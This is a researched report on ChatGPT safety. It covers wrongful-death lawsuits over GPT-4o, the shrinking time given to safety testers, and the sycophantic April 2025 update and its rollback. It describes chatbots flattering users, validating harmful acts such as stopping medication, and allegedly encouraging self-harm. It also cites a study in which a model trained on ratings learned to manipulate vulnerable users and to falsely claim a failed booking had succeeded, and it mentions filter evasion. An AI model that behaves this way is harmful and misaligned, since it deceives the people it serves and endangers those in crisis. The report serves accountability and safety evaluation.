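In November 2025, OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that he had told the chatbot he had repeatedly tried to reach out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

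OpenAI also says that Adam broke its terms of use. Its lawyers argue that he deliberately worked around the safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes their filing, which attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reported that Edelson called the response disturbing and objected to OpenAI trying to find fault with Adam himself.

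The 100 referrals help OpenAI by showing that the safeguards worked many times, but they also help the family by showing that ChatGPT had ample signs of danger while the conversations went on. A court will need to know what the chatbot wrote the rest of the time. OpenAI accuses the family of quoting selectively and has given the court full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account.

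The argument about misuse depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen. It is not unusual for a distressed teenager to hide the reason for a question so that the chatbot will keep answering. Red teamers routinely try such evasions, and a company can include them in its tests. Terms of use may help OpenAI in court, but they do little to protect someone in a crisis.

*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. Social media companies have relied on the same law with mixed success. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that a Californian judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a minor in June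 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm regardless of the content on it. Meta expects to overturn the ruling on appeal. Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for OpenAI than for social media companies, because OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies.

### The rulings so far

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve California cases into one coordinated proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The order set no trial date and paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over, so the Raines had to wait even though they had sued first. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, expects the suits it filed in October 2026 to join the proceeding.

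In the federal case over Soelberg's suicide, OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because the state court was already considering the death of Soelberg's mother, Adams. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, Legal Newsline reported. He reasoned that a court could reach different answers on whether ChatGPT caused the suicide and whether it caused the killing of Adams.

Neither ruling settles whether OpenAI is liable. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted in early 2026 that the court in Raine had not resolved whether the company owed Adam a duty, its product was defective or a defect caused his death. In an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed in May 2025 without deciding whether a chatbot is legally a product.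 The parties then settled, leaving that question open. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### Would more testing have found the fault?

Even if ChatGPT contributed to these deaths, extending the May 2024 tests would probably not have prevented them. Those tests concerned catastrophic risks, so OpenAI would have learned little from another month of them about how the model treated lonely users. The ordinary safety evaluations did cover suicide, but a model can answer a direct question about suicide well and still respond badly after months of intimate conversation.

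Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, began using ChatGPT for technical questions in November 2023 and was confiding in it by March 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026) acknowledges that when she first mentioned suicide, an earlier model encouraged her to contact a helpline and people she trusted. GPT-4o replaced that model in May 2024, and the complaint describes its replies as appropriate for the rest of the year. In January 2025, when she wrote about hurting herself, GPT-4o still encouraged her to seek human contact. Alice died in July 2025. Her mother's lawyers blame a series of updates between November 2024 and July 2025, which they say made the model more emotional, more agreeable and better at remembering earlier conversations.

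On this account, a test in May 2024 that asked GPT-4o about suicide would have produced acceptable answers, however many weeks it lasted, because OpenAI had not yet made the changes that the family blames. According to Dataconomy, the Raines' amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI weakened its protections against suicide in February 2025, nine months after the launch. The sycophantic update of late April 2025 came after Adam's death and so cannot explain it. If the family's allegations are correct, OpenAI needed to test every significant update as carefully as a new model.

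Other plaintiffs do blame the model as OpenAI first released it. In a press release on the November 2025 suits, Tech Justice Law said that earlier versions of ChatGPT lacked GPT-4o's memory, imitation of empathy and flattery. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* reports that the son had a screenshot from April 2024 in which ChatGPT refused to answer a question about recreational drugs. His parents allege that the refusals stopped after GPT-4o arrived. OpenAI could have checked for such a change within hours by putting the same questions to both models and comparing the answers.

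Detecting a fault that develops over months calls for a more elaborate test. Clinicians could write profiles of people in different kinds of distress, and a second model could play each of them through hundreds of messages, with ChatGPT's memory switched on. Testers would then score the whole exchange on whether the chatbot still recommended outside help near the end, had begun to discourage contact with family, or had come to agree with beliefs it questioned at the start. They would repeat each conversation many times, because the replies vary, and run the previous version of the model for comparison. Software can generate months of conversation in a few hours, so the test could fit even into a hurried schedule.

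Such a simulation can show what the chatbot writes, but not how months of use affect a person. Only a very large trial with real users could measure that. If a model caused a serious crisis in one user in 100,000 over six months, a six-month trial with 10,000 people would have less than a 10% chance of including even one case. For a 95% chance, OpenAI would need about 300,000 participants, and should expect to harm three of them. It would also need a comparison group, since some crises have nothing to do with a chatbot. A simulation is the better first step because it puts no users at risk and can directly test for most of the behaviour that the plaintiffs describe.

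Finding a fault in a model helps only if the company acts on it. The November suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. If the plaintiffs prove this, OpenAI already knew enough to delay the launch, and more tests would have added little. Even a year after the launch, OpenAI's procedure did not allow testers' unease about a model's manner to block a release.

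### Safeguards added later

The Raines asked the court to order mandatory age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to any conversation about self-harm methods. OpenAI introduced parental controls after Adam's death, according to a related headline in Claims Journal (2025). The controls can protect only children whose parents know about them and turn them on. They do not protect adults, who account for most of the deaths in the lawsuits filed in November 2025.

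OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing its retirement. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) reports that Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle who used the model, died the day before the removal, according to the medical examiner's estimate. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that the model encouraged her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and dismissed her symptoms. The medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death. In response to the suit, an OpenAI spokesperson said that newer models were better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

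This is the company's own assessment of its products, and the newest lawsuits give some reason for doubt. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after GPT-4o was withdrawn. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, that the chatbot had been told his age, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. If the allegations are true, there was time to intervene, and neither the newer model nor the new safeguards led anyone to do so.

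Nobody can tell from one death whether the safeguards have made such failures rarer. Lawsuits cover only the conversations that ended badly, because someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue. TechCrunch's *Seven more families are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in suicides* (2025) cited OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week. If a new model responded well to 99.9% of them, about 1,000 people a week would still receive a poor response. To show improvement, OpenAI would need to let independent clinicians compare how often the old and new models failed in similar long conversations, including ones where the user tried to evade the filters.

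Alerts to families or emergency services also lead to errors. Many people who mention suicide are not in immediate danger, and some confide in a chatbot because they cannot safely talk to the people at home. If OpenAI wrongly raised the alarm for 1% of a million people each week, it would send 10,000 mistaken alerts a week. Some users might then stop mentioning suicide, which would make the danger harder to detect. Testing can help a company choose a threshold for alerts, but any threshold will miss some people in danger and needlessly expose others.

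### What damages can and cannot do

If the families win, OpenAI will have to pay them damages. A wrongful-death claim compensates relatives for what they have lost, including the dead person's financial support and company. A survival action, which Carrier's mother is also bringing, pursues claims that the dead person could have made. Courts award money for these losses because it is the only remedy they can offer, but it cannot bring the person back. In the two-period example, damages would change who bears the loss of 30 but would not reduce it.

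Damages can do more for users who survived. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are suing over psychosis they attribute to ChatGPT, are now recovering, though they may have lasting harm. Money could pay for their treatment and replace lost earnings, which would help restore part of their former lives. In the same press release, Mathias Habib's father said he "can no longer talk" to his son.

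A lawsuit can also protect other people. Several plaintiffs want the court to order safeguards as well as damages, and liability can be a deterrent. However, the Raines sued 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, and OpenAI retired the model before any court had considered whether it was defective. A company deciding how long to test its next chatbot still does not know how much it would have to pay for a preventable death.

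Suing is also hard on bereaved families. Because OpenAI disputes the cause of Adam's death, his life and relationships have become evidence. The company asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended his memorial, along with any photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

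## OpenAI's o3 and the shrinking time for safety tests

After squeezing a major set of GPT-4o evaluations into one week in May 2024, OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testing periods were still shrinking. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) says that eight people, OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they now had "just days" to evaluate new models. The Financial Times story came out five days before OpenAI released o3, a "reasoning" model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers.

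GPT-4 went through six months of testing before OpenAI released it in March 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who objected to the shorter testing time: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The Financial Times' sources blamed competition from companies such as Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), they also described less thorough tests and fewer resources for reducing the risks that testers found.

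The comparison between six months and a few days may exaggerate the change, because the first figure covers the whole testing campaign for GPT-4 and the second is the time particular people had with newer models. It is more telling that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, as TechBriefly also reports. A test lasting a few days would presumably have missed them. But the testers may have thought of the right test late, or needed most of the two months to build it. In either case, later teams could have run the same test on a new model almost at once.

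According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI defended its faster schedule by saying that it had automated many of its tests, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time when the testers already know what to look for. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a new model overnight, but somebody has to write the questions, and a model with new abilities needs new ones.

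OpenAI had committed to testing how dangerous its models could become if someone trained them for misuse, for example to help make a biological weapon, but the sources also complained that it had largely stopped doing so. Such testing involves fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on specially collected material, and then having experts assess the result. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The company's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such results for newer models. OpenAI replied that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

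### Tests on an earlier version

OpenAI also ran some safety tests on checkpoints, earlier versions of models that it continued to develop before release. The Decoder reported that a former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

OpenAI may be right in most cases, but outsiders cannot confirm that from a general assurance. A late change that improves a model's mathematics might not affect its answers about explosives, or it might make the model better at planning an attack. OpenAI could settle the question for a particular model by running the same tests on the checkpoint and the final version and publishing both sets of scores.

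Outside groups have also tested early versions of other models. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. According to Google, outside groups tested only an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model that year. They therefore could not check whether Google had fixed the problems they found or whether later training had introduced new ones.

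Longer tests carry the same risk. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may change so much during four weeks of testing that outside evaluators end up studying something too different from what the public gets. A company can reduce this problem by giving evaluators a checkpoint early and the final version for the last few days. The evaluators would do the slow work of designing and building tests on the checkpoint, then rerun those tests on the final version.

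### What testers can do in a week or a month

Outside evaluators who have one to three weeks to test a model can usually find only obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can try basic prompts, use familiar red-teaming methods and run public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. This gives a rough idea of what the model can do, but they rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons.

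Evaluators also have little time to build a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools, track its progress and work through a long task. Without a good scaffold, a capable model may fail for trivial reasons. It might be able to break into a computer but repeatedly enter a command in a format the testing software cannot read. A hurried evaluator could mistake this for a lack of ability, while a criminal with months to work could fix the problem.

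METR had this difficulty with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. The model did no better on METR's tasks than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. Its performance had improved substantially after a little work on the scaffold, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable. METR had access for about ten days. With more time, it might have found that the model was considerably more capable, or found good reason to rule that out.

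*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a better scaffold, training in tool use or a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning can each raise a model's scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. As an example of a thorough effort, it describes an imaginary developer whose team of six spends eight weeks bringing out a model's full abilities. That is 48 person-weeks of work, compared with four for a team of four with one week of access.

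Longer access lets evaluators design tests for the specific model, correct mistakes and repeat the tests enough times to be confident in the results. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. They acknowledge that it also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release. They base their conclusions on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody has tested these conclusions by giving comparable teams the same model for one, three and six weeks and counting what each found.

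### How long outside testers get

The published figures describe different kinds of testing, so they do not form a precise trend.

| Model | Released | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months for the whole campaign | The Decoder |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for the preparedness evaluations | Washington Post |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | One week for METR, on an earlier checkpoint | METR |
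| o3 | April 2025 | Days, and less than a week for some testers | City AM |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | One week for outside evaluators | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week for Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Charnock and colleagues |

The two Claude models come from Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, so OpenAI was not the only company to give testers little time. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues noted that some recent evaluations had lasted longer and had let testers read a model's intermediate reasoning, but found that outside evaluators still generally got days rather than weeks of access. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 could change this, because evaluators working inside a company do not have to wait to be sent a nearly finished model.

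The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives companies one official figure to aim at. It covers general-purpose AI models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. As an example, the code says that "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most of the risks and methods it covers. Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate time on the same terms as company staff.

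The code commits companies to allowing adequate time, so Charnock and colleagues overstate it when they at one point describe the 20 days as a requirement. A company could argue that a shorter period was adequate for a simple test it had used before. The code is also voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, and is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must still send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, according to the text reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). The office could use that report to question a company that had given its testers only three days.

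One of the two exceptions to the rule on outside evaluators applies when a company searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that starts searching only when the model is ready could therefore need eight working weeks, four to find evaluators and four for the tests.

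The other exception is for a model about as safe as one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must have no other reason to expect greater danger. This saves outside evaluators from spending a month on every small update, but it works only if the benchmarks measure what changed. An update that made a chatbot warmer and more flattering might not change its scores in biology and computer security.

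The code would probably not have required a month of tests for the kind of harm at issue in the GPT-4o lawsuits. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and manipulation aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Companies must also consider other dangers, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health and sexual images made without consent. But companies have more freedom to decide whether these dangers reach the required scale.

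### Time to consider the results

Evaluators can finish their tests on schedule and still not have enough time to interpret the results. OpenAI's preparedness team had this problem with GPT-4o. A score just below a danger threshold might mean that the model is safe enough, that the test made it too easy for the model to fail by accident, or that the model would cross the threshold with a better scaffold. Staff may need to read transcripts, consult a specialist or repeat part of the test to find out which.

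STREAM, a standard for reports on tests for chemical and biological dangers, asks companies to disclose how much time their safety teams had to interpret the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts. To meet the minimum, a company has to make some statement about this time. For full credit, it has to give a rough figure, such as a range of dates or a number of days. The sample text describes a company that finishes its tests on 23 December, gives the team from 1 to 15 January to discuss the results, and releases the model on 25 January. McCaslin and colleagues regard a few hours or days as a sign of haste.

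Other parts of the standard would help readers judge how informative the testing was. A company should identify the exact version it tested, which would show whether it had relied on checkpoints. It should also report how many times it ran each test, how hard the testers tried to get around the safeguards, and whether staff disagreed about what the results meant. If OpenAI had published such a report with GPT-4o, the public would have learned of the one-week schedule from the company instead of from anonymous employees two months later.

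STREAM measures the quality of the report, not the tests, so a company could get full credit for disclosing that its safety team had only one afternoon for testing. Disclosure would still put some pressure on the company, because customers, journalists and regulators could compare it with its rivals. But disclosure might also encourage a company to wait out the safety team's two weeks without giving anyone the authority to delay the release.

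### When another week is worth it

The benefit of an additional week depends on what the testers would do with it. Suppose evaluators need three days to get the model working on their computers, eight to build a new test, four to correct it, three to run it and two to analyse the results, for a total of 20 business days. If the company cuts the period by a quarter, to 15 days, the evaluators get no results because they have not yet run the test. But if they have a prepared test that takes four days, they finish within the first week, and the next three weeks add little.

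More staff can shorten some of these stages. Two people can build separate parts of a test at once, but they can't analyse the results until the test has run. More computing power helps most with repetition. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, 50 attempts have about a 64% chance of revealing it, and 150 have about 95%. If each attempt takes an hour, 150 would take more than six days one after another, but evaluators with enough computers could run them all in an hour. If the model never succeeds because the scaffold is faulty, more attempts won't show whether it is dangerous.

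People may also have to read what the model wrote. At five minutes each, 10,000 transcripts would take one person about 21 weeks and ten people about two weeks. Another model can save much of this time by picking out the most suspicious transcripts, but the evaluators then depend on it to detect a kind of failure they may not have seen before.

A company can also make a short test better by giving evaluators deeper access. Many can only send requests to a model and read its answers, sometimes along with its intermediate reasoning. Charnock and colleagues describe several additions, including a version of the model trained without the usual refusals, so that evaluators don't spend their time getting around them, and access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a particular dangerous word, an evaluator with this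 access can read the figure directly, while one who sees only answers might need tens of thousands of attempts to measure it. Full access to the model's internal workings allows even more thorough tests, but it also increases the risk that someone leaks or steals valuable information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and recording what evaluators do.

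Waiting another week can be worthwhile even if it improves the tests only slightly. In the earlier example, a feature had a 20% chance of causing lasting harm, with a loss of 30 per period against a benefit of 10 if it was harmless. Suppose the period is 26 weeks and the tests so far would have caught half of all harmful features. If they have found nothing wrong, the company can release the feature now or test for another week and have 25 weeks of use left. Before any results are known, a policy of stopping the tests at this point has an expected value of 5. Testing for the extra week is better if it raises the share of harmful features caught to more than about 53%. If the company expected to replace the feature after 13 weeks, the tests would have to catch about 57%, because a week's delay would take up a larger share of the feature's useful life.

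Finishing a half-built test could easily add three percentage points, while repeating a benchmark that the model has already passed many times probably would not. OpenAI could reasonably release a slightly modified model after a few days if good automated tests covered everything that had changed. The case for such a short testing period was weaker for o3, which was more capable than earlier models in areas such as biology and computer security. If OpenAI had discovered a danger after release, it could have withdrawn o3 but not instructions that a user had already copied.

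Who tests a model can matter more than how long the testing lasts. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies' internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine from their own position. A security researcher may immediately recognise a manipulative reply that a child would take for friendly conversation. Four more weeks with the same team might therefore reveal less than two days with a child psychologist or a dementia specialist. Williams and Scurrell support their argument with documented incidents and research on human development, but they have not compared the two kinds of team directly.

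They also argue that competition leads companies to cut short the search for failures. Companies most neglect slow harms, they argue, such as dependence on a chatbot or the gradual loss of a skill, because these are hard to trace to a product. Even the six months of testing for GPT-4 would barely have been enough to observe such effects in real users, so companies also have to follow users after release. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they used for accuracy, changes in behaviour and misuse. Among small firms, the figure was 9%.

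## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

On 24 April 2025, eight days after releasing o3, OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users so heavily that the company withdrew it within a week. Some of OpenAI's staff had had doubts about the update before the launch, and the earlier version it restored was also too agreeable.

### From rollout to rollback

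OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle and published little about it, although Altman said on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Complaints began almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that ChatGPT told a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. More worryingly, it reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

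OpenAI's staff followed early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that a system prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does. On Monday 28 April the company therefore began a full rollback, spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users had the older version by Tuesday morning, The Decoder (2025) reported, and paying users got it later that day.

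### How users' ratings encouraged flattery

A model's behaviour depends on the balance between the reward signals in its training. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

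A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40% and the primary signal itself is unchanged, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes answers like it more common.

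The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI later found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined the update on the Monday blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

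Ratings also come too early to capture some of the harm. Someone might give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages them to leave their job, and regret the decision months later. In its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had warned about this kind of training. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It soon learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. In one experiment only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, but the model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and still gave the others appropriate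 advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language than they had before training.

The experiment differed from OpenAI's training in important ways. Another model played the users, the descriptions of vulnerable users contained clear hints that they were gullible or dependent, and the main experiments had no other reward signal to restrain the model being trained. We therefore cannot infer from the study how often ChatGPT manipulated anyone, but it does show that good results for the average user can hide bad treatment of a small group.

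### Why the checks did not stop it

The automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour, has a section against it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

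The safety evaluations tested mostly for misuse, so they would probably have missed an over-enthusiastic reply to a well-meaning user. A modest update like this one would not normally have gone through red teaming.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of the new version, a candidate known inside OpenAI as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. A helpful chatbot could produce both results, but so could a flattering one. Flattery turned up in ordinary conversations, so the test must have included plenty of it, and it raised the update's scores on OpenAI's measures. The test was small, but testing ten times as many people would have produced the same misleading result with more confidence.

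Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly "off", but accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users. Three employees added that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but nobody recorded it as a test result.

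OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update because a few expert testers felt uneasy about it, even though it had good scores and test users were satisfied. OpenAI released the update and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". How poor the decision was at the time depends partly on the expert testers' record. Their unease was weak evidence if they felt uneasy about most updates and most turned out well, but if they rarely objected, it was a strong reason to spend a few more days finding out what bothered them.

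### What a small user test can miss

Almost any user could encounter the flattery, but few were likely to suffer a serious crisis because of it. If *p* is the chance that a user suffers a given harm, a test on *n* users has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of including at least one case. In the earlier example of a harm that strikes one user in 100,000, *p* is 0.00001. The last column of the table assumes that the company recognises only one case in five.

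| Users in the test | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 18% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 45% |
| 1,500,000 | 15 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, the same rate of one in 100,000 would mean about 5,000 cases. A company could test a model on 10,000 people, find no cases and still harm thousands after release.

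In April 2025, OpenAI was poorly equipped to recognise such cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Such signs are difficult to recognise even for a company that is looking for them. In a later post about improving ChatGPT's grasp of context, OpenAI wrote that signs of danger can be subtle, or scattered across messages in an otherwise ordinary conversation.

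An automated search would find more cases but would also produce false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. Among 500 million people, it would find about 4,950 of the 5,000 cases and flag roughly 500,000 people who were not in danger, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

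Staff would then have to work out whether the new version had caused the crises they found. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 300,000 people would include about 210 such users whichever version they used. Three extra cases would not stand out, because chance could easily move that total up or down by 14. OpenAI would need around 110 million people in each half of the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the old and new versions. A test that large would not be useful, because it would expose a large part of the public to the harm.

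A better method is to test the new version in many high-risk conversations before anyone uses it. A thousand conversations with simulated users who are losing touch with reality would reveal more about this fault than a month of ordinary use by 10,000 volunteers. OpenAI now runs tests like this, but it did not have a full set of them in April 2025.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also said it would give more weight to expert trials and add a sycophancy test to its release process. For some updates, it planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch. It promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

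The company had put part of this into practice by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Its engineers scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Sycophantic answers were also less common in early A/B tests, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, according to the GPT-5 system card. A company that trains a model on a score and then judges it by a similar one may overestimate the improvement, so tests by outsiders are important.

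In October 2025, OpenAI added two related dangers, emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models. On deliberately difficult conversations, the GPT-5 version then in use had behaved as OpenAI wanted only 27% of the time when users showed signs of serious mental illness, and 50% when they showed signs of emotional reliance. The updated version scored 92% and 97%. OpenAI had released GPT-5 to hundreds of millions of people three months after its promises, before these tests were in place.

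Clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, which makes it hard to set a precise standard for blocking a release.

Outside researchers have since found improvements too. A study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 performed much more safely than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These results suggest that OpenAI's newer models are better, but they don't show whether a tester's unease would now be enough to stop a launch.

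The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned all employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### A quick correction or an ignored warning?

Supporters of iterative deployment can point to the speed of the rollback. Users noticed the fault within hours, OpenAI acknowledged it by Sunday, and nobody was using the faulty version by Tuesday night. The company then published an unusually frank explanation and began to build the test it had lacked. Finding the fault in the laboratory might have taken much longer, because OpenAI's own measures were favourable.

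This is persuasive about HH but less so about the sycophancy as a whole. The rollback restored GG, an update from late March that was itself sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported Altman's acknowledgement that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. The company adjusted the restored model's system prompt, but GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until August. Users were exposed to some degree of sycophancy for months, although HH itself was in use for less than a week.

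The correction also depended on users disliking the fault. HH's praise was so excessive that people made fun of it in public. A chatbot that is slightly too agreeable produces few complaints and more daily visits, so a milder version would have looked like a success under the same monitoring. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters did not trace these cases to HH specifically, and some of the families' lawsuits concern other versions of GPT-4o.

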